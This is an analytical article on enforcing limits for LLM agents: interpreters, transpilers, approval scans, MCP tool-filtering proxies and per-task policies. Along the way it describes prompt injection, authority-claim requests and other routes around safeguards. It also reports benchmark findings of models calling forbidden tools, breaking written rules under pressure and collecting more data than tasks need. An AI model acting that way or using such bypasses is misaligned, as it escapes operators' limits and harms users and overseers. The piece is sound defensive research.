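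Checking during the run also has an advantage, because the interpreter can examine values as well as text. Hugging Face said in a release post that the interpreter now inspects every value an operation returns, allowing ordinary ones such as numbers, strings and lists, and blocking dangerous functions and modules. This check can catch a forbidden function that a program reaches without using its name, which a filter that searches for names would miss.

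The import list is coarse, like allow-lists of tool names and shell commands. Hugging Face gives the example of Pillow, a harmless image package. If a developer permits it, an agent can save thousands of images and fill the disk, and no rule stops it because every operation is permitted.

### Six advisories

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* lists five flaws in smolagents up to May 2026, and OSV, another vulnerability database, has a sixth. Four of them concern the local interpreter.

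The most serious of the four let an attacker use approved modules and functions to run any code on the host machine. GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) rates its severity 10 out of 10 and lists 1.17.0 as the first fixed version. Each item on the allow-list had looked safe to whoever approved it, but together the items permitted much more than the list appeared to allow.

In September 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) reported that the interpreter didn't fully check Python's special attributes, which give access to the language's internal workings. An attacker could exploit this by using prompt injection to make the agent write a malicious program. Version 1.21.0 contained a fix, but according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) it was incomplete and left a weakness in the code for function calls, `with` blocks and assignments such as `x += 1`. In May 2026 the advisory listed no fixed version,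 and NIST's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* records that the vendor didn't respond when contacted.

Interpreters of this kind have separate code for each type of operation, and a rule about attributes has to hold in all of it. The 2025 fix apparently covered some types and missed others, which is a failure of complete mediation. Every language feature the developers add is another place where they can forget the rule.

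GitLab's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker misdirect web requests made from the interpreter, perhaps to services that only the host machine can reach. It affects versions up to 1.24.0, and the advisory listed no fix as of June 2026. The web library involved isn't among the default imports, so the flaw presumably affects only agents whose developers permitted that library and therefore requests to any address.

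The other two advisories concern parts of smolagents outside the interpreter. One is about a search function in its web browser tool, and the other, GitLab's *CVE-2025-14931* (2025), is about the component that sends programs to a remote sandbox. The component loaded data in Python's pickle format, which can run code when loaded, so an attacker could take over the affected installation. GitLab listed no fixed version as of June 2026. But according to Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, the reference for version 1.26.0, the component now accepts only the safer JSON format unless a developer turns pickle on, which presumably removes the problem for most users.

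Hugging Face has become much more cautious about the local interpreter. An early version of its *Secure code execution* called the interpreter "designed for security" but said it wasn't watertight. The reference for version 1.26.0 says "It is not a security sandbox" and tells developers to run untrusted code remotely. The package page for 1.25.0 says attackers can bypass the restrictions.

The newer wording is right, and the interpreter remains useful for catching mistakes by a model that no attacker is manipulating. It is a poor choice for an agent that reads web pages, because those pages can contain prompt injections. In the 2025 documentation, local execution was the default, so developers had to choose the safer option themselves.

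### STELP's lists, validator and repairs

*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the bank Capital One that does more of the checking before a program starts. The name stands for Secure Transpiler and Executor of LLM-Generated Programs. A transpiler usually converts code from one language into another, but STELP converts Python into Python with safety controls added.

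An operator first chooses a "safe grammar", the subset of Python that programs may use. STELP parses each program, and its validator compares the syntax tree with that subset. If the whole tree passes, STELP replaces each operation with a function that performs it under the operator's controls, then runs the result statement by statement. The researchers used this configuration in their safety tests:

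| Part of the configuration | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Permitted grammar | constructs such as assignments, `if`, `for`, function definitions and function calls |
| Permitted built-in functions | about two dozen, including `len`, `max`, `print` and `sorted` |
| Permitted imports | eight standard modules, including `math` and `re` |
| Bans in the validator | calls to `eval` and `exec`, and loops that start with `while True` |
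| Limits | 100,000 rounds per loop, five levels of nested loops, a stack depth of 20 and 200 milliseconds in total |

STELP's validator refuses `eval` and `exec`, two especially dangerous functions, before a program starts. Neither is on the list of permitted functions, so STELP would refuse them even without this ban, but normally not until the program called them, which is when it checks the list.

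Operators can also list the permitted tools. STELP sends tool calls through a separate proxy, sets a time limit for each, and retries those that fail. Retrying is sensible for a search but risky for a payment, because a call that timed out may still have gone through.

When STELP refuses a program, it collects the error and the rule that the program broke. A second language model turns these into a short explanation in plain English, for example that the program called a forbidden function and should avoid it. The model that wrote the program then tries again. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, this repaired 90.2% of programs in fewer than two retries, while 8% needed more than ten. Shinde and colleagues attribute the cases that needed more than ten mostly to the model's difficulty with the task.

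The explanations also help a model that is following an attacker's instructions, because each refusal reveals something about the rules. With a block-list, the attacker can use these refusals to look for a form that isn't banned. An allow-list reveals less, because learning that one function is forbidden doesn't identify a permitted function that does the same harm.

### Which checks cover the whole program

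STELP's validator reads the entire program beforehand, but several of its rules still apply only during the run:

| Check | smolagents' local interpreter | STELP |
|---|---|---|
| Is the syntax valid? | before the run | before the run |
| Does the program use only permitted kinds of operation? | when it reaches each one | before the run |
| Does it import only permitted modules? | when it reaches the import | probably before the run |
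| Does it contain a `while True` loop? | stops the loop after a million rounds | before the run |
| Does it call only permitted functions and tools? | when it reaches the call | when it reaches the call, except for `eval` and `exec` |
| Does it stay within its time limit? | during the run | during the run |

The row on functions and tools matters most for an agent, because its programs affect the world through tools. One example program in *STELP* searches Wikipedia, adds something to a database and then tries to open a network connection. The program starts because its grammar is acceptable, and the first two calls run because both tools are on the allow-list. STELP refuses the program only when it reaches the forbidden function on the last line, after the database has changed.

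Imports can also be checked before a program runs. KodeAgent's *Code Security*, the documentation of a small open-source agent, describes a syntax check and then an import check, both before the program runs in a sandbox.

### What the STELP tests measured

The main test uses HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises with solutions. Llama 3.3 70B inserted unsafe code into copies of the solutions, and people discarded the copies where the insertion was wrong or irrelevant. This left 470 unsafe programs with twelve kinds of weakness, including infinite loops and opening files that a program shouldn't read.

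STELP blocked all 470 unsafe programs and correctly ran 98.1% of the safe ones, so it wrongly refused about three. By comparison, CodeShield, a Meta tool that searches generated code for insecure patterns, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones.

These results are weaker than they look, mainly because Shinde and colleagues gave STELP the smallest set of permissions that would let the test's safe programs run, then adjusted it slightly. An operator can't do this for programs that an agent hasn't written yet. Some new programs will need a harmless function that nobody listed, so STELP would probably refuse more than 1.9% of harmless programs. Even at that rate, if an agent wrote 10,000 programs, ten of them harmful, STELP would refuse about 190 harmless ones.

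The comparison also favours STELP. Shinde and colleagues' own feature table lists CodeShield as supporting only two of the twelve kinds of weakness.

The reasons for the 470 refusals are more informative than the perfect score:

| Reason | Programs | When STELP could tell |
|---|---|---|
| A function that isn't permitted | 311 | before the run for `eval` and `exec`, otherwise at the call |
| A `while True` loop | 70 | before the run |
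| An import that isn't permitted | 22 | probably before the run |
| Too much time or too deep a stack | 30 | during the run |
| Ordinary errors, such as dividing by zero | 30 | during the run |
| A kind of operation that isn't permitted | 5 | before the run |
| Too many nested loops | 2 | unclear |

The validator certainly stopped 75 programs before they started, and at least 60 others were already running when they stopped. The 30 ordinary errors hardly count as detections, since normal Python would probably have stopped those programs too.

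The score is the same whether a refusal comes before the run or halfway through it. This matters little for HumanEval, whose solutions mostly just calculate an answer, but it matters a lot for an agent that sends emails, because some may already have gone out by the time of a halfway refusal.

The researchers tested whether STELP changes what programs do by running 361 samples from a public dataset of Python programs. All gave the right output. However, the researchers had selected samples compatible with the configuration, so the result doesn't show how many ordinary programs STELP would accept.

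STELP adds little overhead to most programs. Across 262 samples, each run 30 times, the median overhead was 0.19 milliseconds. The mean was 4.93 milliseconds because a few programs slowed down much more, the worst by 520 milliseconds. Loops add more overhead because STELP applies its controls again in every round. The median delay is negligible for an agent that waits a second for a web search, but the slower loops might matter for one that processes a large table.

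### A program refused at its fourth step

Suppose an office assistant has to move Lee, an employee, to a later flight. The agent writes this program:

```
booking = find_booking("Lee")
cancel_flight(booking)
send_email("Lee", "You are now on the 3 pm flight")
buy_ticket("Lee", "3 pm")
update_calendar("Lee", "3 pm")
```

The office hasn't given the agent permission to use `buy_ticket`, because it charges a company card. The other four tools are on the allow-list. If the harness checks each call as it comes up, it refuses the program at step four, after three steps have taken effect:

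| Step | What has happened | Can the office undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the booking | the program has read a record | there is nothing to undo |
| 2. Cancel the flight | Lee's seat is gone | only if the airline still has a seat, perhaps at a higher price |
| 3. Send the email | Lee has read that the new flight is booked | no, though the office can send a correction |

Nobody attacked this agent, and every call that ran was one the office had approved. The harm came from stopping in the middle. Three possible times for the check give three different outcomes:

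| When the harness checks | Steps that take effect | Lee's situation |
|---|---|---|
| Before step one | none | still has the original flight |
| At step four | 1 to 3 | has no flight and believes otherwise |
| After the program ends | 1 to 5 | has the new flight, on a card that the agent wasn't allowed to use |

For Lee, refusal at step four is the worst of the three, because detection afterwards at least leaves a finished job, and the office can decide what to do about the charge. If step four instead deleted every booking in the company, stopping just before it would be far better than discovering the deletion later, even with one flight missing. A refusal midway is better than detection afterwards if the forbidden step does more harm than the unfinished work.

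Refusing the program before its first step avoids both kinds of harm. That is easy here because the program's text names all five tools. The harness can collect the names from the syntax tree and find that `buy_ticket` is not on the allow-list. Semantic Kernel's repaired validator already applies such a rule to the function calls in a filter.

Checking a program before it runs also makes repairs safer. If the check refuses it, the agent can write a new program that asks a colleague to buy the ticket before it cancels anything. But if the refusal comes at step four, a repaired program that starts from the beginning would try to cancel the flight again and send Lee a second email, so the agent has to work out which steps already ran and leave them out. STELP's repair loop has this problem whenever a program has called a tool before the refusal, as in the Wikipedia example.

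The main cost is that the harness will refuse some programs that would have done nothing wrong. Suppose the agent puts the purchase inside an `if` statement, so that it happens only when the airline can't move the existing ticket for free. If the airline can, the program never buys anything. A check at each call would let it finish, whereas a check of the whole text refuses it because `buy_ticket` appears there. With *W* for the calls written in a program, *X* for the calls that it executes and *F* for the permitted functions, the two rules are:

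- before the run: *W* ⊆ *F*
- during the run: *X* ⊆ *F*

If the text names every function that the program can call, then *X* ⊆ *W*, and a program that passes the earlier check also passes the later one. Python doesn't guarantee this, because a program can choose a function while it runs, so the harness has to refuse calls whose target it can't determine from the text. This also rules out some harmless programs, which seems an acceptable tradeoff for agents that mostly call tools by name. An early refusal requires one more attempt by the model but leaves nothing to clean up.

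An early check has to run before anything that could cause harm, including the harness's startup steps. Flaws revealed in September 2026 caused coding agents to run a repository's code before asking whether the user trusted the repository.

### Approval before the program starts

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that adds policies to CUGA, an open-source agent for office work. Before a program written by the agent runs, the system scans it for calls to tools that an administrator has marked as sensitive. If it finds one, it pauses until a person approves, or approves automatically if the administrator has chosen that.

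In the second of two demonstration scenarios, a user asks the agent to delete every contact in a customer database. A separate policy, called an Intent Guard, detects the request and blocks it before it reaches the agent. The demonstration then covers the case where an attacker has found a wording that gets past the guard. The agent writes code to delete a database, the scan finds the tool call, and nothing runs until a person decides whether to allow it.

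The scan is more reliable than the guard here because a program that calls the tool directly has to use the tool's name. The guard has to recognise requests for deletion from keywords or similarity in meaning, and users can phrase those requests in many ways.

In the flight example, an approval policy for `buy_ticket` would pause the program while Lee still had a seat. The approver would also see the whole plan and might notice that it cancels the old flight before booking the new one. Someone who approves calls one at a time sees only a cancellation, which looks reasonable.

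The approval policies work as a block-list, however, so a new deletion tool runs without approval until an administrator marks it. To deny by default, an operator would have to require approval for every tool outside a permitted set.

There are no measurements of how well the approval step works. Shlomov and colleagues instead tested whether their policies help agents finish office tasks. With the policies, the success rate of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 75% to 100% on 27 customer-care tasks for an insurer. On 26 harder business tasks it rose from 49.2% to 82.3%, though the agent used nearly twice as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

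In another experiment on the business tasks, the researchers added five policies in stages. Four gave the agent instructions for particular kinds of question, one warned it about unreliable tools, and none required approval. The gains therefore come from better guidance, and they don't measure how often the scan finds a dangerous call or how often people approve one by mistake.

### Values that nobody knows beforehand

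A check before the run can't cover everything, because some of what matters doesn't exist yet. Consider a program that looks up a customer's address and sends a report there:

```
address = find_address("Lee")
send_email(address, report)
```

Both tools are permitted, so the program passes. Whether it is safe depends on the address, which the harness can check only after the first line has run. If an attacker has changed the customer record, the report goes to the attacker. The misdirected web requests in smolagents were similar in that the library was permitted but the destination was the problem.

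Quantities raise the same difficulty. A loop that deletes every record matching a search might delete three million records when the person who approved the program in advance expected three. Turing's proof also shows that no general method can determine how long a program will take. STELP's tests included deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, and STELP needed its time limit to stop them.

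Checks before the run are still useful even though the harness has to monitor the run anyway, because the two kinds of check catch different things. The harness could have told from the text of the flight program that step four would fail, so waiting until then gained nothing. The harness should refuse whatever it can before the run and handle the rest with limits during the run, such as a maximum number of deletions, a list of permitted recipients, and a time limit. Operating-system sandboxes add limits that hold even if the harness has analyzed the program incorrectly.

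A limit during the run can still stop a program halfway, with the same consequences as the refusal at step four. The harness can reduce the damage by holding back effects that don't have to be immediate. It could keep emails in an outbox until the program ends and discard them if the program stops early. Many databases can similarly undo a group of changes. Holding back an effect doesn't work when a later step needs its result, such as the reference number of a new booking.

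Another option is to split the task into two programs. The first only looks things up, so little is lost if a limit stops it. The agent then writes the second with the results filled in, so the harness can check `send_email("lee@example.com", report)` against a list of recipients before anything leaves the machine. This takes one more model call, which cancels some of the saving in steps from writing programs, but the call is worth making when a report can't be taken back once it is sent.

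## A tool list in the prompt and the same list enforced by a proxy

A harness can also act before the agent writes a call or a program, by showing the model only the tools it may use. A simpler method is to list the permitted tools in the prompt and trust the model to comply. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tried both methods with the same lists and counted how often models chose a forbidden tool.

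The experiment uses MCP, in which the agent's software gets a server's tool descriptions through `tools/list` before it sends any `tools/call`. Uppala's proxy sits between the software and the server, and it can shorten the list and refuse calls.

The proxy uses attribute-based access control. This method bases decisions on characteristics of the requester, the object and the circumstances, not only on the requester's identity (*Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, 2025). Uppala's version uses only the agent's role and each tool's subject tags. An analytics agent can see tools tagged `analytics` but not those tagged `payments`.

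### 200 requests for the wrong agent

Uppala built a registry of 507 tools for real services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, then wrote 200 requests by hand. For each request, the best-fitting tool is outside the agent's domain. For example, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a refund.

The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They faced each request under three conditions. In the first, they saw between 71 and 182 tools from both domains, with no guidance. In the second, they saw the same tools, but the prompt named the permitted ones and forbade all others. In the third, the proxy showed them only the permitted tools. The measure was the unauthorized invocation rate:

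rate = requests where the model chose a tool from the forbidden domain ÷ all requests

| Model | No guidance | List in the prompt | List enforced by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

### How often models ignored the written list

Only the violation rates with the list in the prompt show whether the models obeyed instructions. The list prevented most violations by Llama and Haiku but only about a quarter of Qwen's. In the runs without guidance, nobody had told the models which tools were forbidden, yet Uppala's abstract reports those rates as violations "even when explicitly instructed not to".

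Results also depended on how the request was worded. With the list in the prompt, the rates were:

| Kind of request | Example | Qwen | Llama | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the forbidden action | update a client's record and charge their card | 34% | 6% | 12% |
| Implies it | an audit found users who shouldn't have access, so revoke it | 58% | 6% | 12% |
| Claims authority | revoke these access tokens, with an administrator's approval | 34% | 4% | 22% |
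| Adds it to a permitted step | merge a fix, then test it by charging an account | 22% | 0% | 0% |

Without the list, claims of authority worked on Haiku 96% of the time, so the list helped a great deal even in that case. Uppala concludes that general capability doesn't predict compliance, but three models are too few to establish that.

The test also made compliance unusually hard, because the models had to choose a tool every time. An analytics agent asked for a refund should normally call no tool. In a follow-up, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With the list in the prompt, Haiku called no tool in 99% of cases, so it chose a forbidden one in at most 1%. The forced choice may therefore explain much of its 11.5%. But the requests were different, and Haiku may have been reluctant to use tools at all, since it succeeded on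 only 19.3% of harmless requests in the same condition. Llama declined 13% of the impossible requests and Qwen 35%. Uppala doesn't report how many of their calls went to forbidden tools.

All three models were already old or small when the experiment appeared. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 more recent open models in 97 workplace scenarios where an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule. When the user stated the rule in the instruction, the models broke it in 4.7% of runs, or 8.5% when the harness pressed them to finish. When the same rule was in an internal document, they broke it in 32.2% of runs, or 43.6% under pressure. Ignorance of the rule rarely explains this, because the agent had already opened the relevant text in 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure.

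Written rules therefore work much better in the prompt than in a document the agent has to consult. The choice of model matters even more, since violation rates under pressure for rules in documents ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. However, a proxy that only hides whole tools couldn't have enforced most of these rules, because they protected particular items, such as a payment that still needed a signature.

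### Why the proxy's rate is zero

The zero violation rate in Uppala's results follows from the design. A model that must choose from a list of analytics tools can't choose a payments tool, so the rate would have been zero for any model and any set of requests. This guarantee is stronger than a measurement could give, because zero violations in 200 trials would be compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%. But the guarantee holds only if the proxy's code and the tags are correct.

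If tags(*t*) are the tags on tool *t*, and allowed(*r*) are the tags that role *r* may use, the proxy shows the tool when

tags(*t*) ∩ allowed(*r*) ≠ ∅

This rule denies by default, because a tool with no tags stays hidden from everyone. A tool with several tags is visible if any one of them is permitted, so an analytics agent could see a tool tagged both `analytics` and `payments`, even if the tool moves money. Requiring every tag to be permitted would prevent that, but untagged tools would then pass unless the rule also required at least one tag. Uppala's measure relies on the same tags as the proxy, so a wrongly tagged payments tool wouldn't count as a violation.

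An agent can also have a rate of zero without behaving sensibly. Running an irrelevant analytics report in response to a refund request counts as a success. Hiding the tools helped some models decline the impossible requests. Qwen's share of cases with no call rose from 35% to 86%, and Llama's rose from 13% to 29%, so Llama still called a permitted tool in 71% of cases.

On 140 harmless requests within the agent's role, Llama succeeded more often with hidden tools than with the written list (82.1% versus 77.9%), but Qwen succeeded less often (48.6% versus 60.7%). The proxy refused none of the permitted calls. Uppala attributes the differences to the change in visible tools, but that doesn't explain why Qwen did worse with fewer tools to choose from.

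The proxy added a median delay of 1.5 milliseconds to a request for the tool list, and 1% of requests took longer than 4.4 milliseconds. A database lookup accounted for nearly all of this time. Uppala took these measurements on a single machine and gives no separate figure for the check on each call. Even a delay several times longer would hardly matter, though, because the model takes at least half a second to respond.

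### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

The proxy checks an agent's permissions twice. It removes forbidden tools from the list the model receives, and when a call arrives, it checks the requested tool against the registry again before passing the call on. The two checks cover different failures:

| Situation | Hiding tools from the model | Checking each call |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden tool fits the request best | the model doesn't know about it | the model may request it, but the proxy refuses |
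| The model requests a tool that wasn't on its list | no protection | the proxy refuses |
| An administrator withdraws permission after the model has received the list | no protection until the list is refreshed | the proxy refuses |
| A forbidden tool's description contains misleading text | the model never reads it | no protection |
| The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | no protection | protection only if the check examines the arguments |

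A model can request an unlisted tool because it made up the name or because a prompt injection supplied it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026) describes a server for managing Kubernetes with settings that restricted agents to read-only or named tools. The server applied these restrictions when listing tools but did not check calls against them, so a client that knew the name of a hidden tool could still run it. Version 3.6.0 applied the restrictions to calls as well.

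Checking only the calls is safer because it stops the forbidden action, but the model may keep trying, and each attempt wastes a step. In one category of tests in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted prohibited calls in 82 of 100 runs, and the environment blocked them. Uppala's main test doesn't show how well the second check works, because the models chose only from lists that the proxy had already filtered.

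Uppala's claim that MCP has no native way to restrict tools by an agent's role is less true of the July 2026 version. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to return different tool lists depending on the caller's authorization, and requires it to implement proper access controls. Remote calls now carry the tool's name in a header, so a proxy can check the name without reading the rest of the message.

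The July version also lets software store tool lists for reuse. According to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server must mark each list "public" or "private" to control whether shared intermediaries may store it. If a server filters lists by role but marks them public, an intermediary could give one agent another's list. The check on each call would still block the forbidden tools.

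### Threats that the proxy doesn't cover

Uppala excludes three threats. The first is a stolen signing key. Each agent identifies itself with a signed token that contains its role, and the proxy accepts the role in any token with a valid signature. Someone with the key could issue a token for any role, and it would pass both checks.

A corrupted registry would also defeat both checks, because they take the tools' tags from it. An attacker who controlled a tool server could instead put misleading instructions in the description of a permitted tool. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) warns more generally against trusting whatever tools a server advertises, since an operator who approves a server hasn't necessarily approved every tool on it.

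The remaining threat is delegation. Suppose an analytics agent can't issue refunds but can ask a payments agent for help. The payments agent sends the call with its own token, and the proxy approves it because nothing in the call shows that the request came from an agent that lacked permission. *SMCP* (2026) proposes attaching the chain of delegation to every call so that the tool server can use it in its decision. The server would then need a rule for whose permissions count. The safest rule would allow only what every agent in the chain may do, but it would also block legitimate delegation, such as when the payments agent's job is to handle refunds for other agents.

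### GitLab's hidden tools

GitLab introduced a similar control for its own agents in June 2026. Previously, an agent approved for a project could use any of its tools without further review. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes three settings for each tool: Always Allow, Always Ask and Always Deny. A denied tool is invisible to the agent, as it is under a whole-tool deny rule in Claude Code. If its plan needs the tool anyway, the agent gets an error.

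By default, GitLab lets agents use tools that only read without approval, but requires approval for tools that write or delete. A project can tighten its group's rules but can't loosen them. If GitLab persistently fails to look up the rules, the agent gets no tools. But according to the same page, a tool with no rule at any level runs without approval. This is hard to reconcile with the other defaults, unless it refers to tools that GitLab hasn't classified.

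The feature is still in beta, and its rules don't apply to agents that run in GitLab's automated build system, where there may be no one watching. Enforcement in code editors and terminals was also still off by default in early December 2026, according to `duo_workflow_local_tool_governance`, GitLab's public issue for part of the rollout. One problem still open there was that a stored approval could let a tool run even though an administrator had set it to Always Ask.

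GitLab had already fixed two other problems. The system had treated missing policy data as if there were no restrictions. It also hadn't checked which task a token belonged to, so an agent could use a genuine, permissive token from one task in another with stricter rules.

### Permitted tools with harmful arguments

A tool list can't stop an agent from misusing a tool it needs. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks that had tempting but unnecessary shortcuts and no attacker. The more capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, mostly by collecting more data than the task required. Using tools beyond those permitted was much less common, at 13% to 19% of tasks. The study used tasks designed to provoke overreach, and the boundaries were partly unwritten, so these figures don't show how often models overstep in ordinary use.

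Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, tested a permission layer that can also examine arguments. One of its rules permits file operations only inside the project folder, for example, and another allows ten shell commands a minute. The layer can ask for approval when a call's risk score reaches a threshold *τ*:

*w*ₜ · *r*(tool) + *w*ₐ · *r*(arguments) + *w*꜀ · *r*(context) ≥ *τ*

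Here *r* is the risk from each source, and the weights *w* determine how much each one counts.

No model took part in the test. Sigdel and Baral replayed recorded sequences of tool calls on simulated tools, altered 20% of the eligible calls to make them unsafe or invalid, and added faults such as timeouts in some runs. They ran five sets of rules 45 times each, with each set adding to the one before:

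| Rules | Unsafe calls stopped | Harmless calls refused | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Valid argument types | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Lists of allowed and denied tools | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Argument limits and budgets | 59.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Approvals and removal of secrets from outputs | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The tool lists stopped nothing in Sigdel and Baral's test, and this differs from Uppala's result largely because the two tests used different kinds of misuse. Uppala's requests always called for a forbidden tool, so removing that tool was enough. Sigdel and Baral mostly put harmful arguments into calls to ordinary tools. An agent that edits a project needs a tool for writing files, and a list that permits the tool permits it for every file.

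Argument limits and budgets made the largest difference, but Sigdel and Baral introduced them together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Budgets can catch misuse that is spread over several calls. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* describes a model that split a payment into two smaller transfers, breaking a rule against dividing payments to avoid scrutiny. A limit on the total would catch this even if a check on the size of each transfer missed it.

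The test provides little evidence about approvals. With approvals, the share of unsafe calls stopped rose from 59.7% to 68.1%, but this difference could be due to chance. The layer recorded only about one approval in 45 runs, and the approver was simulated.

Refusing 6.7% of harmless calls would be a serious problem in normal use. If an agent made 10,000 calls, ten of them unsafe, the strictest rules would stop about seven of the unsafe calls and refuse about 670 harmless ones. The detector for secrets found 87.5% of the planted secrets, but only about one in six of its warnings was correct.

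The fall in completed tasks, from 16 of 45 to 3, is probably larger than it would be with a live agent, which could correct the file path and try again after a refusal, because a recorded sequence is fixed. The baseline of 16 may also be too high. Sigdel and Baral count a task as successful only if it breaks no policy, but a run with no policy presumably can't break one, so some of the 16 successes may include unsafe calls.

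Checks can even help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes small programs that examine a call's arguments and the state of a database before the call runs. In a benchmark that judges the database's final state, these checks could raise the success rate by blocking forbidden changes that would otherwise have gone unnoticed and made the task impossible to complete.

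## Sapien: a policy written for each task

The lists and rules described so far mostly stay the same whatever the user asks for, which suits a general-purpose assistant badly. It needs a payment tool to refund someone, but not to summarise an inbox. If *W*ₜ is the set of calls that task *t* needs, a fixed allow-list that lets every task finish has to contain all of these sets. During task *t* it therefore permits the following calls for no reason:

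(*W*₁ ∪ *W*₂ ∪ … ∪ *W*ₙ) − *W*ₜ

Leaving out the payment tool would shrink this set, but refunds would then fail.

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, found both problems in a small agent that handles files and email. The agent completed none of 20 tasks under a fixed policy that forbade all changes. It completed 12.2 on average under a policy that permitted everything except deletion, but that policy didn't stop it from forwarding security emails when a planted message contained instructions to do so. In their system, Conseca, a model writes a new policy for each request. The agent completed 12.0 tasks with Conseca, compared with 14 with no policy. Conseca also blocked the forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in urgent emails. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*,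 Google Cloud now uses the design in its platform for business agents.

In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent starts, drafts a policy for the task, and reviews the draft against a checklist. Ordinary software called the enforcer then compares every tool call the agent proposes with the policy and refuses any that doesn't fit.

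Tiffany and colleagues argue that using one model to restrain another isn't circular, because the policy writer never reads the emails and web pages where an attacker could hide instructions, and because translating one request is a narrower job than carrying it out over dozens of steps. Their design assumes that an attacker may control the agent completely but can't alter the request or the tool documentation. Misleading tool descriptions, one of the threats to Uppala's proxy, would violate the assumption about the documentation.

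### How an earlier call limits a later one

One of their examples is the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". An allow-list for this task has to include `list_transactions` and `send_money`, which lets the agent pay any amount to anyone. Nobody can write the correct recipient into the policy beforehand, because the agent learns who that is only by reading the transactions.

Sapien's policies are stateful, meaning that what they permit depends on what the agent has already done and what the tools returned. In Sapien's notation, a policy for the refund might look like this:

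```
list_transactions@seen .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(paid_last_week),
           amount=PREDICATE(amount_last_week))
```

The dot means "followed by", and `@seen` stores the list of transactions. The two predicates are short Python functions, also written by the model, that look for the proposed recipient and amount in the stored list. Suppose last week's only incoming payment was 40 euros from Ana, and the agent makes these calls in order:

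| Proposed call | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| `send_money("Ana", 40)` | refuses | the agent hasn't read the transactions yet |
| `list_transactions()` | runs | it is the first step |
| `send_money("Eve", 40)` | refuses | Eve sent nothing last week |
| `send_money("Ana", 400)` | refuses | no payment of 400 arrived |
| `send_money("Ana", 40)` | runs | both values are in the list |
| `send_money("Ana", 40)` | refuses | the policy has only one payment step |

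An allow-list of tools would have permitted all six.

Policies can also allow alternative steps, repeated steps and steps from separate subtasks in mixed order. Ordinary code cannot check some conditions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. For these, the policy can ask a yes-or-no question of a model that sees only the two texts. This is a much narrower task than a classifier has when it must judge each action. If an attacker fools this model, the policy's other conditions still apply.

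### Why refusals go back to the agent

When Sapien refuses a call, it shows the agent which argument failed and the code of the failed check. It doesn't prompt the user, because Tiffany and colleagues think that would shift the work of enforcement back to the user.

This works well on long tasks. In their tests on Toolathlon, a benchmark whose tasks take dozens of steps, agents got past 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short tasks, agents followed only 17 of 54 refusals with a permitted call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most of those refusals blocked the action the user had asked for, such as changing the amount of a scheduled payment, so the agent had no other way to complete the task. A user could have quickly decided many of these cases. Tiffany and colleagues suggest adding a confirmation step for risky actions after Sapien's check, but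 that step would only apply to calls that Sapien had already permitted.

### Results with and without the policy

The researchers paired AgentDojo's 97 tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work with the benchmark's attacks to get 949 cases. Toolathlon has 108 tasks and more than 600 tools but no attacks, so they wrote 212. They compared Sapien with an agent that had no policy and with one limited to a list of tools that a model chose for each task.

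Sapien's security test is stricter than most. It assumes the attacker already controls the agent, then checks whether any sequence of calls the policy permits would achieve the attacker's goal. An agent without a policy fails every case by definition, although real models resist many injections.

| | No policy | Tool list for each task | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks still possible, four models | 100% | 13.2–17.3% | 4.8–6.8% |
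| Toolathlon attacks still possible, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 67.6% | 35.4% |
| AgentDojo tasks lost compared with no policy, out of 97 | – | 0–2 | 1–5 |
| Average time for a Toolathlon task, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

On a sample of 20 Toolathlon tasks with four models, agents completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 of 80 without a policy, so the loss was small there too.

The tool lists did much worse on Toolathlon because Tiffany and colleagues wrote attacks that misuse tools the task needs. In one, the agent has to summarise interview feedback, and the attacker tries to turn a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. Such attacks are realistic, but Sapien's large lead on this benchmark is partly due to the choice to test them.

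Sapien can't stop most attacks of this kind either. On both benchmarks, more than 80% of the attacks that remained possible depended on meaning, usually the content of a file, message or final answer. For example, a rule can specify the name of the summary file but can't check whether the summary is accurate.

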